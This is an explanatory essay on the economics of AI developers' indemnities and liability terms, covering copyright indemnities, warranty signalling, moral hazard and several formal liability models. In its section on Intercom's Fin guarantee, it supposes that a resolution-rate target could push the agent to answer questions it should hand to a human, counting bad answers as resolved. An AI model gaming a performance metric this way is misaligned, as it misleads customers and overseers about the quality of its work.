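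This suggests that business customers are fairly alert to copyright risk, which Datoo named as their biggest legal worry about generative AI. They may even overestimate it. They are probably much less alert to the chance that a maintenance guide will leave out the step of cutting power. If so, developers have offered indemnities for a risk where bearing the loss adds little to their incentive to invest in safety.

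Shavell describes an electric pencil sharpener that occasionally throws off slivers of wood. Buyers who think this never happens won't pay for a warranty that covers it. The warranty would cost the manufacturer money, so the manufacturer leaves it out and then has too little reason to fix the sharpener. Similarly, an AI developer's indemnity would add the most incentive to invest in safety if it covered risks that users overlook, but users won't pay for that coverage.

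The argument for voluntary indemnities is stronger when users know that the average product is risky but can't tell which developers are careful. They won't learn this quickly from experience. Geistfeld considers a defect that doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A customer who used the product a thousand times would have about a 10% chance of seeing an accident with the safe version and an 18% chance with the unsafe one, so the customer could hardly tell them apart.

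A careful developer then can't charge more than a careless one. Daughety and Reinganum show that every developer takes minimal care and that users expect this and pay accordingly. In the example, the product costs users $50 million a year in price and losses together. A full indemnity would make it worthwhile for the developer to spend the $5 million, and the total would fall to $41 million plus legal costs. If legal costs are below $9 million, the developer has a reason to offer the indemnity voluntarily. Separately, an indemnity might help users identify careful developers.

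Even here, bargaining could remove the incentive. Suppose the developer has already spent its $5 million on safety and expects claims to cost it $6 million in compensation and $2 million in legal fees. Its customers could then offer to give up the indemnity for a $7 million discount. They would bear $6 million of losses and the developer would save $8 million, so each side would gain $1 million. But a developer that expects this offer has no reason to spend the $5 million in the first place. Thousands of customers on standard terms are unlikely to bargain like this, though a few very large ones might.

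Competition can also reduce the cover. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by the economists Albert Choi and Kathryn Spier in which some buyers are less likely to have accidents than others. Sellers attract the low-risk buyers with a cheaper contract that pays less than full compensation, so the sellers have too little reason to take care.

Insurance can reduce customers' demand for safer models, much as ignorance does. If a customer's insurer will pay for an accident and charges the same premium whichever model the customer uses, the customer has no reason to pay for a safer model.

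### Passing the cost on

A developer that gives an indemnity will try to recover the cost through a higher price, which economists call pass-through. Even if users end up paying for the claims this way, the indemnity can still affect how much the developer does to prevent them.

A developer that indemnifies its users has an incentive to invest in safety because it keeps the savings from lower claims, at least until its competitors catch up. Suppose two developers both give a full indemnity. The one that spends nothing on safety has to charge $50 million to break even, while the one that spends $5 million has to charge only $41 million. If the first tries to pass on its $20 million of claims to its customers, they can switch to the second.

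A monopolist that bears its customers' losses still has an incentive to invest in safety, even though those customers can't switch to a competitor. For example, if it charges $60 million, it makes a profit of $10 million when it is careless and $19 million when it is careful. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* finds that under strict liability, a firm with market power chooses the best accident probability even when buyers underestimate their losses, although the industry produces too little.

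Reimbursement would remove the incentive to invest in safety. If customers repay the developer's actual costs claim by claim, preventing a claim saves the developer nothing. Indemnities from customers to developers work this way, cutting the developer's loss share, s, to zero for any claim the customer repays in full. A general price rise also recovers the money, but it does not change s.

Passing liability costs on to customers through higher prices can even reduce harm, because fewer people buy the product. In an example of Shavell's, a product costs $12 to make with proper care and still causes $3 of expected harm to strangers. Five customers value it at $40, $20, $17, $13 and $11. If the maker doesn't have to pay for the remaining harm, it charges $12 and four of them buy, including one who gets $13 of value from a product that costs society $15. If the maker does have to pay, it charges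 $15 and only three buy. If an AI developer raised its price in the same way, customers who valued its chatbot at only slightly more than the old price might similarly stop buying it.

However, users also pay for the lawyers. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. In the study-guide case, the figure was $1.50. An indemnity that leads to more litigation could therefore raise the price without improving safety if customers already judge the risk correctly.

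### A model provider and its business customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, applies similar reasoning to a model provider and the competing firms that build on its model, such as the travel agencies mentioned earlier. In the basic version, the provider bears none of the loss.

The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm separately over the access fee. The firms then decide how much further training to do themselves, and finally compete for consumers.

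Tsoy assumes that training makes accidents rarer but with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety data behind its model. The b/N^β term is the accident cost that more data can reduce, a is the rest of the cost, and β measures how quickly the data helps. If β is 1 and the firm itself pays for the last of the training, the N it wants grows with the square root of b, so b has to quadruple before the firm wants twice as much safety data.

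The firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model, but the provider has to share the gain with them. Suppose $10 million of training would save four firms $4 million each, or $16 million in total. If each firm splits its gain evenly with the provider, the provider collects only $8 million in extra fees, so it doesn't do the training. The firms would be willing to cover the remaining $2 million together, but each bargains alone.

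Tsoy concludes that the provider may underinvest in safety for this reason. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, since each gains at the others' expense.

In an appendix, the provider is also liable and is assumed to charge per token (a short piece of text). New liability gives the provider and the firms more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the product less profitable, so they produce less and have less to gain from making it safer. Their safety spending depends on the reducible accident cost multiplied by the profit margin before that cost is subtracted. Suppose the margin is 50 cents and the reducible cost is 2 cents, which multiply to 100. If liability adds 0.1 cents of reducible cost, the result rises to 105, and the incentive to invest rises with it. If liability also adds 5 cents of cost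 that training cannot remove, the margin falls to 45 cents, the result falls to 94.5, and investment falls too.

If a regulator instead only splits the existing liability between the provider and the firms, the provider's fees rise, but safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. A voluntary indemnity is probably closer to this case, since it mostly shifts to the provider losses that customers already bear. If so, the model predicts that an indemnity would raise the provider's fees without changing its safety spending.

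That prediction depends on the firms knowing how much safer each amount of training makes the model, so it is another version of the case where m is 1. A travel agency that can't measure how often a chatbot gives bad legal advice won't pay the right amount for an improvement. Moving the loss to the provider could then increase safety spending.

Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors whose frequency falls predictably as training data grows, not catastrophic risks. It therefore gives no reason to think that liability would or wouldn't make a developer spend more on preventing biological weapons or loss of control.

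### Covering one hazard and not the others

An indemnity for one kind of harm may also affect what the developer spends on preventing other kinds. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time preparing pupils for the test and may spend less on things the test doesn't measure, such as encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary is therefore sometimes better than a bonus.

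An output indemnity is a bit like a bonus for preventing infringement. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers, who can work on copyright filters or on preventing dangerous advice. The expected harm from each hazard is $24 million divided by one plus the number of engineers working on it. At first the developer bears 20% of the losses from each hazard. An indemnity then raises its share of the copyright losses to 80%.

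| | Engineers on copyright | Engineers on advice | Copyright harm | Advice harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | 5 | 5 | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Copyright indemnity, same team | 7 | 3 | $3 million | $6 million | $9 million |
| Copyright indemnity, two new engineers | 7 | 5 | $3 million | $4 million | $7 million |

With a fixed team, the developer minimises its own costs by moving two engineers from work on dangerous advice to work on copyright. Infringement falls by a quarter, as the indemnity's supporters would hope, but total harm rises. If the developer instead hires two more engineers for copyright, it can keep everyone working on dangerous advice, and total harm falls.

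Tsoy makes an assumption like the one in the last row. When Tsoy's model includes several safety properties, the provider chooses its investment in each one separately, so spending more on one never means spending less on another. This seems reasonable for a rich company over several years, but less so in the weeks before a release, when the people who understand the AI model are busy and work on one property takes their time away from another. Spending on one property is also less likely to reduce spending on another where the same work serves both, as some monitoring might.

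Covering dangerous advice at the same 80% would restore the even split of engineers, five and five, but dangerous advice is harder to cover. Copyright is unusually easy because the rights holder can compare two texts and a court can put a sum on each work. Someone who makes a bad decision on a chatbot's advice may never find out that the advice was wrong, in which case the developer never faces a claim.

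## Whether an indemnity shows that a product is safe

An indemnity shows quality only if it is a signal, meaning an offer that would be too expensive for the maker of a worse product to copy. Customers can rarely measure how often a model fails, so they might judge it by what its developer will agree to pay for. A developer that offers to cover failures presumably doesn't expect many. The carmaker Volvo has made the reverse argument, that a company that refuses liability for its self-driving cars lacks confidence in them.

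### When only the safe developer can afford the promise

Suppose each customer will pay $5 more for a model they think is safe. Under a broad indemnity, claims would cost a safe developer $2 per customer and an unsafe one $10. The safe developer offers the indemnity and gains $3 per customer. The unsafe developer would lose $5 per customer by offering it, so it doesn't, and customers can tell the two developers apart from their contracts alone.

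Now suppose that exclusions cut the cost of claims to $0.50 for the safe developer and $2 for the unsafe one.

| Indemnity | Value of seeming safe | Claims, safe developer | Claims, unsafe developer | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | $5 | $2 | $10 | Only the safe developer |
| With exclusions | $5 | $0.50 | $2 | Both |

The unsafe developer still pays four times as much in claims, but it makes the same promise because the $2 in claims is less than the $5 it gains from buyers' trust. Customers therefore can't use the promise to tell which product is safer. The promise can signal safety only if it costs the maker of an unsafe product more than buyers' trust is worth.

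Customers who realise this will pay less for the promise, but the unsafe developer may keep making it. If half of all developers are safe, customers might pay only $2.50 extra for a model with an indemnity. The unsafe developer would still gain $0.50 by offering one, and dropping it would reveal that the developer is unsafe. An indemnity can also stop being a sign of safety when trust becomes more valuable. If developers are competing to sign up companies and a customer's trust is worth $12, an unsafe developer will copy even the broad indemnity.

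Advertising is a weaker signal than an indemnity, because any developer can advertise that its model is safe. Wehrt (1998), in *Warranties*, points out that a warranty is credible because courts enforce it, unless the company no longer exists when the defects appear.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion. He imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box and can't lie about the number, but can keep quiet. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, buyers assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number.

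Quality is often hard to check, but a warranty can still work if failure is easy to see. A lawyer can't easily prove that they are good, but they can offer to charge $10,000 if they win and $1,000 if they lose. Grossman argues that buyers who are offered only partial cover will suspect that the seller hopes to leave them with the losses. In his model, even a monopolist with a bad product therefore offers a full warranty. Buyers still can't tell whether the product is good, but they don't need to, because the seller pays when it fails.

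On this theory an AI customer should pay more attention to the exclusions than to the indemnity. Grossman assumes, however, that the seller alone determines how often the product fails, whereas AI customers write the prompts, edit the output and can sometimes switch off the filters. He was also surprised that warranties weren't more common in practice, noting that people can buy health insurance but not usually from their doctor.

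### Dividing the work or exploiting the buyer

In *A theory of the consumer product warranty* (1981), the legal scholar George Priest argues that a warranty makes the maker and the buyer each responsible for the losses they can prevent or insure against more cheaply. In his theory, an exclusion isn't a sign of a bad product. A refrigerator warranty might exclude dislodged shelves, for example, because the owner can put a shelf back for less than it costs to send a repairer. Wehrt observes that makers often give longer cover to parts deep inside a product, which the owner can't reach.

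An older view is that sellers use their bargaining power to promise as little as they can. *The Unconscionably Short Warranty* (2025) makes a related argument, and notes that manufacturers who give a "lifetime" warranty also decide what that term means.

Priest compared the theories using 62 product warranties from 1974. If powerful sellers exploit buyers, large firms and concentrated industries should offer worse terms, but he found no such pattern. The signalling theory did somewhat better, because the prominent terms were similar within each industry, as one would expect if buyers distrust any product that falls below the norm. But the length of a warranty had no apparent relation to how long the product lasted, and Priest concluded that his own theory explained the terms best.

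Whitford (1982), in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, replied that Priest had ruled out only two rival explanations, and not very thoroughly. A warranty may also depend on how involved the company's lawyers were, whose warranty they copied, or whether managers feared regulation. (Congress was considering a warranty law in 1974.) Both clothes-dryer warranties in the sample excluded losses that follow from a breakdown, such as injuries, while none of the kitchen-range warranties did. Whitford found it implausible that dryers injure people in more varied ways than ranges do. He accepted that Priest had identified one of several influences on warranties.

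That seems right for AI contracts too. The exclusion for a customer's own inputs fits Priest's theory, but the one for edited output fits it badly. Moving a comma doesn't make a customer any better at spotting a passage that the model copied, so this exclusion looks more like legal caution or an attempt to avoid paying.

### Whether longer warranties go with better products

In 1999 Hyundai extended the warranty on its cars' engines and transmissions from 5 years or 60,000 miles to 10 years or 100,000 miles. Its share of the US market then rose from 1.1% to 4%. Volkswagen made the opposite change in 2002, and its US sales fell by 30% over three years. *Consumers' perception of a warranty as a signal of quality* (Choi, 2006) gives both examples, but many other things could have affected the sales.

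Choi therefore looked at individual purchases, using a survey of 52,361 US households from 1998 to 2002, of which 1,173 had bought new cars. Buyers were more likely to choose a car with a longer warranty. If they wanted the warranty as insurance, it should matter most to cautious people, whom he identified by the share of their income they spent on car insurance. If they treated it as a signal of quality, it should matter most for cars that the magazine Consumer Reports had not rated. The results supported the signalling explanation but gave only weak support to the insurance one.

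*Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties* (Lázár, 2014) reviews Choi's later work with Ishii, which found that buyers cared much less about the warranty when they already had experience with the brand. Hyundai's two extra years of warranty weren't enough to make up for Honda's better reputation. *Service Competition and Product Quality in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine) estimates that a typical buyer would pay about $850 for a year of warranty, or roughly 3% of the price.

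These results show that car buyers believe a long warranty means a good car. According to Lázár, Chu and Chintagunta (2011) tested whether this belief is correct by comparing quality scores for new cars with the length of the warranty, the price and the main features. Cars with longer engine and transmission warranties scored better, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for the manufacturer. The same happened with the cars' predicted reliability. The researchers concluded that warranties neither signalled quality to buyers nor gave manufacturers an incentive to improve it.

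This is probably too strong. Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz each gave all their models the same length of warranty, so controlling for the manufacturer removes much of the variation in warranty length that could signal quality. A customer choosing between AI developers also cares about differences between companies, which the control removes. Still, the study does not support the idea that promising to pay makes a company build a better product.

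Computer servers are a clearer case of pooling, the economists' term for good and bad makers offering the same terms. Lázár reports that manufacturers offered warranties of similar length and that the major ones didn't change them as their servers improved. Yet Chu and Chintagunta estimated in an earlier study that total manufacturer profits from 1999 to 2004 would have been 82.8% of their actual level if every manufacturer had offered only three months, the shortest period on the market. Sellers can evidently profit a lot from a promise that doesn't help buyers tell which product is better.

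Balachander (2001) shows that the less reliable product may even carry the longer warranty when a new product competes with one that buyers already know. Retailers can also interfere with the signal. *Crossed signals*, which uses a major retailer's data on household appliances and electronics, concludes that independent retailers tend to promote brands with shorter warranties because they want to sell their own extended cover.

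Reputation also affects whether buyers take notice of a warranty. In two studies, Purohit and Srivastava found that people ignored a warranty from a manufacturer with a poor reputation unless a reputable retailer sold the product. Microsoft may provide similar reassurance when it sells OpenAI's models through its cloud with its own indemnity.

### What the AI indemnities show

Adobe's indemnity for Firefly in June 2023 might have been a real signal that the product was safe, because Adobe had chosen the training data carefully and a developer that had scraped the web would presumably have expected more claims. Microsoft, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced indemnities later that year, within fifteen weeks of each other. By the end of the year, developers that had scraped the web were making similar promises, so customers could no longer use an indemnity to find the developer with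 the cleanest data.

Every seller in Grossman's model makes the same promise, so rapid copying doesn't by itself prove that a promise is empty. But his sellers offer full cover, while the AI developers covered only one kind of claim, with a list of exclusions. Anthropic's experience also counts against reading these promises as a sign of quality. The Bartz case showed that a customer would have been wrong to take the company's indemnity for training data as evidence that it had paid for its books.

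Indemnities distinguish large developers from small ones, many of which can't afford the lawsuits. But a small company's model may copy less than a large company's. An indemnity may therefore show that the developer has money, which is useful for a customer to know but has little to do with safety.

Signalling also requires the developer to know how risky its product is. In 2023 nobody knew how the courts would treat training on copyrighted books. Wehrt distinguishes a design flaw, which affects every unit of a product, from a manufacturing flaw, which affects a few. A company that knows about a design flaw won't offer a warranty, but one that doesn't know may offer it by mistake. Most of a model's flaws are like design flaws, because thousands of customers use the same model. A developer that misjudged the risk could sincerely expect its indemnity to cost little, then face claims from many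 customers at once.

An indemnity's exclusions are probably more informative than the indemnity itself. When OpenAI covers text but not synthetic voices or beta services, its legal resources and finances are unlikely to explain the difference, so it most likely reflects a difference in risk.

None of the four large developers' indemnities covers bad advice or bodily injury. Leaving out injuries is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, although Grossman's reasoning implies that customers should assume the worst about both risks. A developer can't easily tell whether a customer will use its model to write birthday cards or maintenance guides, and Priest argues that makers are poor insurers when the risk varies this much between buyers. Choi and Spier (2010) also find, in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, that firms have a private incentive to promise too little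 compensation even when the promise would make them more careful.

Bad advice is also hard to cover in a contract, because customers may never learn that it was bad. Economists call qualities that buyers may be unable to judge even after use "credence" qualities. Wehrt notes that warranties cover only some of the qualities that buyers *can* discover through use.

Other AI failures are as easy to see as a broken engine. Anyone can tell that an agent has paid a supplier $40,000 instead of $4,000. The Chinese carmaker BYD's guarantee for automated parking depends on whether there was a crash, which is also easy to see. Developers could write indemnities for failures like these.

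Customers might not reward a developer for offering a reliable agent with an indemnity, though. Suppose an unreliable agent costs $30 to provide and causes $15 of expected losses, while a reliable one costs $35 and causes $6. With full cover they would sell for $45 and $41, and customers would choose the reliable one. But if customers think the losses are only a third of their true size, the unreliable agent without cover seems to cost them $35 in total ($30 plus $5 of losses), so they choose it. Wehrt describes the same problem with warranties, where buyers who underestimate failures pick both the wrong firm and the wrong contract.

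### Fin's million-dollar guarantee

The software company Intercom does name a measurable failure in its guarantee for Fin, an AI agent that answers customer-service questions. *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* offers new customers a refund of up to $1 million if they aren't satisfied within 90 days. It also offers a payment of $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of a large customer's conversations.

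According to Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, the refund is available only to customers that have used Fin for at least 250 paid conversations, and it covers only what they spent on Fin. For most customers that will be far less than $1 million. Intercom loses a sale if Fin disappoints, but it doesn't compensate the customer for anything that went wrong.

The 65% guarantee is more interesting because the payment doesn't depend on what the customer has spent. It is open to companies in North America and Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month, about an eighth of the number Fin resolves monthly for all its customers. They must also use customer-service software from Intercom or its competitor Zendesk.

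Suppose a good agent falls below 65% for one in twenty such customers and a poor agent for half of them. The guarantee then costs the good agent's maker an average of $50,000 per customer and the poor agent's maker $500,000. If each customer is worth $200,000, only the good agent's maker can afford the offer. These figures are invented, but the 65% threshold looks demanding. Intercom claims an average resolution rate of 76%, while Lightspeed, a customer quoted in Intercom's marketing, reports that Fin resolves "up to 65%" of conversations.

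Customers have to apply, so Intercom could presumably reject those with the hardest questions, and the maker of a poor agent could do the same. Even so, this guarantee comes closer to being a signal of quality than the copyright indemnities do.

Intercom's guarantee is a signal of Fin's performance, not of its safety. Intercom pays if Fin resolves too few conversations, but not because it resolved one badly. If Fin tells a customer the wrong refund policy and they go away happy, the conversation could well count as resolved. The guarantee might even make Fin less safe. Passing a difficult question to a human would tend to lower the resolution rate, so Intercom has a reason to make Fin answer questions it should hand over.

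### A promise made to sell can still bind

The strongest argument for treating AI indemnities as marketing is that rights holders rarely sued users in 2023, so even a developer with a risky model could afford to offer one. Similarly, Warranty Week (2009) reported that "lifetime" warranties on computer-networking equipment cost little more than 90-day ones because the products had so few moving parts. One person in the industry explained the difference between the two by saying, "I think it reflects marketing". If claims are rare for every developer, an indemnity can win customers without showing whose model is safer.

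This is a mostly convincing account of what the indemnities showed customers in 2023, but it doesn't follow that the indemnities have no effect on developers. If a publisher sues, a developer that made the promise to boost sales owes as much as one that made it out of confidence. *A reexamination of the "lemons" market* (1986) considers buyers who can't afford to interpret a warranty before they buy, which prevents warranties from working as signals. In that case, firms still offer warranties, and the outcome is often better, and never worse, than when warranties do work as signals.

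The cost of an indemnity can also rise after a developer offers it. If claims cost the developer $0.50 per customer and lawsuits become ten times as common, the same indemnity costs $5 per customer. If the indemnity is uncapped, the developer bears the whole increase and has a new reason to prevent copying. That incentive lasts only while the developer has to honor the indemnity, and Anthropic has kept more freedom than OpenAI to change its terms.

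For an indemnity to signal safety, customers also have to claim on it. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, studied what happens to signalling when some customers never claim. Two-thirds of the warranties in Priest's sample made the buyer pay to send a defective product back, and Whitford suspected that manufacturers used such terms to discourage claims. Microsoft's demand for a test report could also discourage claims, whatever its purpose.

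On the other hand, Whitford noted that sellers who depend on repeat business don't want customers to discover the limits of a warranty just when something has broken. AI developers bill their customers every month, so they depend on repeat business too. OpenAI might be able to refuse the education company's claim because an editor had corrected the study guides, but nearly all of its customers edit what the model writes, and it would risk losing some of them.

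## What users do once they are covered

A developer that pays every claim generously keeps its customers happy but gives them less reason to avoid claims. Suppose the education company can pay an editor $10,000 a year to compare its study guides with published textbooks, which lowers the chance of a $500,000 lawsuit from 5% to 1%. The check reduces expected losses by $20,000, so a company without an indemnity would pay for it. If the developer covers the whole lawsuit, the check saves the company nothing, so the company lets the editor go. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will pay for the loss.

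Insurers limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer. One way is a deductible, a fixed amount that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. In this case it would have to be at least $250,000 to make the editor worth hiring. Paying only half of every claim would have the same effect in this example, but the two methods differ when losses vary in size. Once a loss exceeds the deductible, the customer has no reason to stop it growing, whereas a customer who pays half of every loss does.

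An insurer can also set a condition, such as a working burglar alarm, and refuse to pay if the customer didn't meet it. AI developers rely almost entirely on conditions and exclusions. A capped indemnity is the opposite of a deductible, because the developer pays the first $60,000 and the customer pays the rest.

A customer with an indemnity still has some reason to be careful, since a lawsuit takes up staff time and may be embarrassing. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that moral hazard is typically greater in insurance against harm to others than in insurance against one's own accidents. People insured against their own accidents still want to avoid getting hurt, however much the insurer pays. In a copyright case the harm falls on the copyright holder, so the customer lacks that reason to take care.

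### When both sides can prevent the loss

Removing the indemnity restores the customer's incentive to take care but weakens the developer's. This is a double moral hazard problem, in which maker and user can each prevent the loss and neither can fully check the other's care. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) models the problem for products sold with a warranty.

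In the model, as Coricelli and Luini explain in *Double Moral Hazard*, the seller and the buyer first agree on a price and a warranty. The seller then decides how well to build the product, and the buyer decides how well to maintain it. Of the two agreed terms, only the warranty can affect these decisions. A bigger warranty gives the seller more reason to take care and the buyer less, which is why Cooper and Ross expect warranties to cover only part of the loss.

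Suppose an AI product causes an expected loss of $10,000. The developer can halve the loss by spending $2,000, and the user can halve it again with a check that costs $1,000.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer only | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| User only | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 2.5 | **5.5** |

It's best if the developer and the user both take care, but no fixed split of the loss will make them both do so. If the user is already checking, the developer's effort prevents a loss of 2.5 at a cost of 2, so the developer will take care only if it bears at least 80% of the loss. If the developer is already taking care, the user's check prevents a loss of 2.5 at a cost of 1, so the user will check only if they bear at least 40%. These minimum shares add up to 120% of the loss.

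If the developer covers the full loss, only the developer takes care and the total is 7. The total is 6 with either no cover or an equal split, because only the user takes care in both cases. Bearing half the loss is enough to make the user check, but not enough to make the developer take care. If the developer bears 70% of the loss, each side takes care only when it expects the other not to, and the total could be 6 or 7.

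Full cover is therefore worse than no indemnity in this example. But if the check cost 3 instead of 1, full cover would be best, because the check would no longer be worth doing in addition to the developer's effort.

The developer's effort and the user's check are substitutes here, because each prevents less when the other is in place. They could also be complements. Citations that a developer adds to its model's answers, for instance, prevent mistakes only when users read them. Coricelli and Luini report that in Cooper and Ross's model, a partial warranty leads both sides to take too little care when their efforts are complements, while the result for substitutes is ambiguous. In Coricelli and Luini's own laboratory market, outcomes with a warranty fell short of the best outcome.

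Involving a third party could avoid the 120% problem. Coricelli and Luini credit Kambhu (1982) with showing that a contract can reach the best outcome if the buyer pays more than the seller receives and a third party keeps the difference. Both sides can then lose heavily from the same failure. An ordinary indemnity can't do this, because whatever the developer pays reduces the user's loss by the same amount.

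Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, suggest varying cover over time instead. A seller builds quality into a product once, before the sale, while the buyer has to look after it for years. Under certain conditions, full cover for a short period followed by none can therefore give both sides good incentives. This fits AI less well, because the developer keeps changing the model and its filters after the sale, and each new output needs its own check.

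### Cover that depends on a check

Now suppose the developer pays the whole loss if the user has checked, and nothing otherwise. If the developer takes care, a user who skips the check saves 1 but faces an expected loss of 5, so the user checks. The developer then bears the entire remaining loss, so its effort is worthwhile too, and the total is 5.5. The condition works because the user's share of the loss now depends on whether the user has checked.

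The developer has to be able to verify that the user did the check, and proving it costs money. If keeping adequate records costs the user 0.75, the total cost rises to 6.25, which is more than it would be with no indemnity. The user would still keep the records to avoid a loss of 5. Users' willingness to comply with a condition therefore doesn't show that the condition is worth its cost.

Microsoft's filter conditions come close to the ideal because a filter is either on or off, and turning it on takes little effort. The testing condition is harder to verify. Microsoft lets customers choose between red teaming (deliberately trying to make the product misbehave), systematic measurement and an equivalent method. Microsoft can easily check whether a customer has a report, but how much testing is enough and how much copying counts as significant are matters of judgement.

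A condition on an indemnity secures only the precaution it names. Microsoft's conditions do not require anyone to read the output before publishing it, so the education company could turn on the filters, test its product, file the report and still let its editor go.

Exclusions for customers who "should have known" about the copying, such as Google's and OpenAI's, can apply to precautions that a list leaves out. If an exclusion applied only to customers who actually knew, a company would be safer without an editor, because it couldn't know about copying that nobody had looked for.

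Such an exclusion can be vague and still work, as long as it defeats careless users' claims much more often than careful users'. Suppose it defeats 10% of claims when the user has checked and 60% when the user hasn't. If the developer takes care, the user's total cost is 1.25 with checking and 3 without, so the user checks. The developer still pays 90% of the loss, which is enough to make its own effort worthwhile.

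If the exclusion instead defeats half of all claims, however careful the user was, it only splits the loss equally, and the total goes back to 6. In this example, the developer stops taking care once the exclusion defeats more than a fifth of careful users' claims. OpenAI's exclusion for edited output does badly by this standard. Customers who check for copied passages will probably also change the text, so the exclusion may defeat careful customers' claims more often than careless ones'.

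A vague standard can also lead customers to take too much care. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, note that when courts make mistakes about who was negligent, people often take more precautions than are worthwhile. They are discussing a legal standard for AI manufacturers, but the point also applies to a customer who doesn't know what it "should have known".

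### An expert who can verify the AI

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the developer's investment and the user's checking together. An expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, chooses between a safe activity and a risky one that might harm a client. The AI recommends one of them. Its recommendation is correct if the AI is reliable on that occasion, and has an even chance of being correct if the AI is hallucinating. The expert can verify the recommendation at a cost, which catches some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

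The developer, a monopolist, can invest to make hallucinations rarer. Everyone knows how accurate the technology was to begin with, but the expert can't see how much the developer has invested. The developer and the expert can both afford to pay for any harm, and the expert's reputation also suffers if the client is harmed.

De Chiara and colleagues compare three rules. Under operator liability, the expert pays for the harm. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the expert followed the AI's recommendation. Under conditional liability, the developer pays only if the expert verified the recommendation first.

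In their numerical example, the risky activity earns the expert 4. It has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20 to the client and costing the expert 4 in reputation. Verifying costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these figures, the model gives the following net benefits, after subtracting the harm and all costs:

| Rule | Does the expert verify? | AI initially right 60% of the time | 75% | 85% |
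|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator liability | Yes | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Developer liability | No | Not sold | 0.99 | 1.78 |
| Conditional, expert can prove what the check found | Yes | **0.31** | **1.19** | **1.79** |
| Conditional, expert can prove only that a check took place | For show | Not sold | 0.86 | 1.65 |

Under operator liability, the expert verifies the AI's output, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because it doesn't pay for the harm and couldn't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. Under developer liability, the developer raises the AI's accuracy from 75% to about 82%, but the expert stops verifying. This expert would follow the AI even if it were right only half the time, since the activity earns 4 and the expected damage to the expert's reputation would be only 1.2. The client's expected harm would then be 6.

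Developer liability works better when the AI is accurate, because verification catches few errors and the developer's investment matters more. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves. They find that developer liability is always better than operator liability for activities so safe that the expert would go ahead even without advice.

Conditional liability does best in the example, as it did in the simpler one, but only if the expert can prove what the check found. Otherwise the expert pays for a check to shift the liability, then ignores the result and goes ahead. An AI customer could treat Microsoft's test report the same way, which is presumably why Microsoft wants to see the mitigations as well as the results.

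The developer also invests much less under conditional liability, and most under the rule that makes the user careless. When liability is conditional, the expert catches 80% of the hallucinations before they do any harm, so the developer gains 80% less from preventing one and raises accuracy only from 75% to about 76%.

De Chiara and colleagues also argue that developer liability can make experts reluctant to use AI, but this seems mistaken. They reason that an expert with a reputation to protect would foresee not bothering to verify the AI's output, and so would choose the safe activity instead. But an expert who would verify and go ahead under operator liability could do the same under developer liability, with less to lose. The condition in their proof could hold only if verification caught more than 100% of hallucinations, which is impossible.

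Developer liability can still reduce adoption by raising the price. When the AI is right only 60% of the time, a developer that has to pay for the harm would need to charge more than the expert is willing to pay, so it doesn't sell the product. Under operator liability, the developer does sell it, because the expert's checks make even a poor AI worth using.

These results depend on the developer's investment being hidden from buyers. If buyers could see the AI's accuracy, operator liability would produce the best outcome, since the expert would pay more for a better AI. Real customers can read benchmark scores but rarely measure failures themselves, so they fall somewhere between these two cases.

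De Chiara and colleagues suggest that their model also applies to copyright, where a music producer might or might not notice that an AI's melody belongs to someone else. They think Microsoft's 2023 promise to indemnify users could encourage adoption and even commit Microsoft to invest more in avoiding infringement. This is a prediction from the model, not evidence about what Microsoft did.

### Users who trust the AI too much

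De Chiara and colleagues assume that users judge the AI's accuracy correctly on average. Obidzinski and Oytana drop this assumption. In their model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI that predicts, for example, whether a patient has cancer. The user then decides how much effort to put into judging whether treatment would help. A wrong decision harms a third party, and a liability rule divides the cost between the manufacturer and the user.

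If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule makes them fully liable. They then put in the right amount of effort, and the manufacturer chooses the right accuracy because users will pay for it. Obidzinski and Oytana reach this result, unlike De Chiara and colleagues, because users in their model can respond to improvements in the AI.

If users overestimate the AI's accuracy, they put in too little effort. In the model, a user's incentive to put in more effort is proportional to the error rate they expect times their share of the liability. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and the user thinks it is wrong 5% of the time, the user has half the incentive they would have if they knew the true rate. An indemnity for half of the loss would then leave a quarter of the full incentive.

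The same mistake matters more when the AI is very accurate. A user who overestimates accuracy by half a percentage point loses a twentieth of the incentive if the true error rate is 10%, but half of it if the true rate is 1%.

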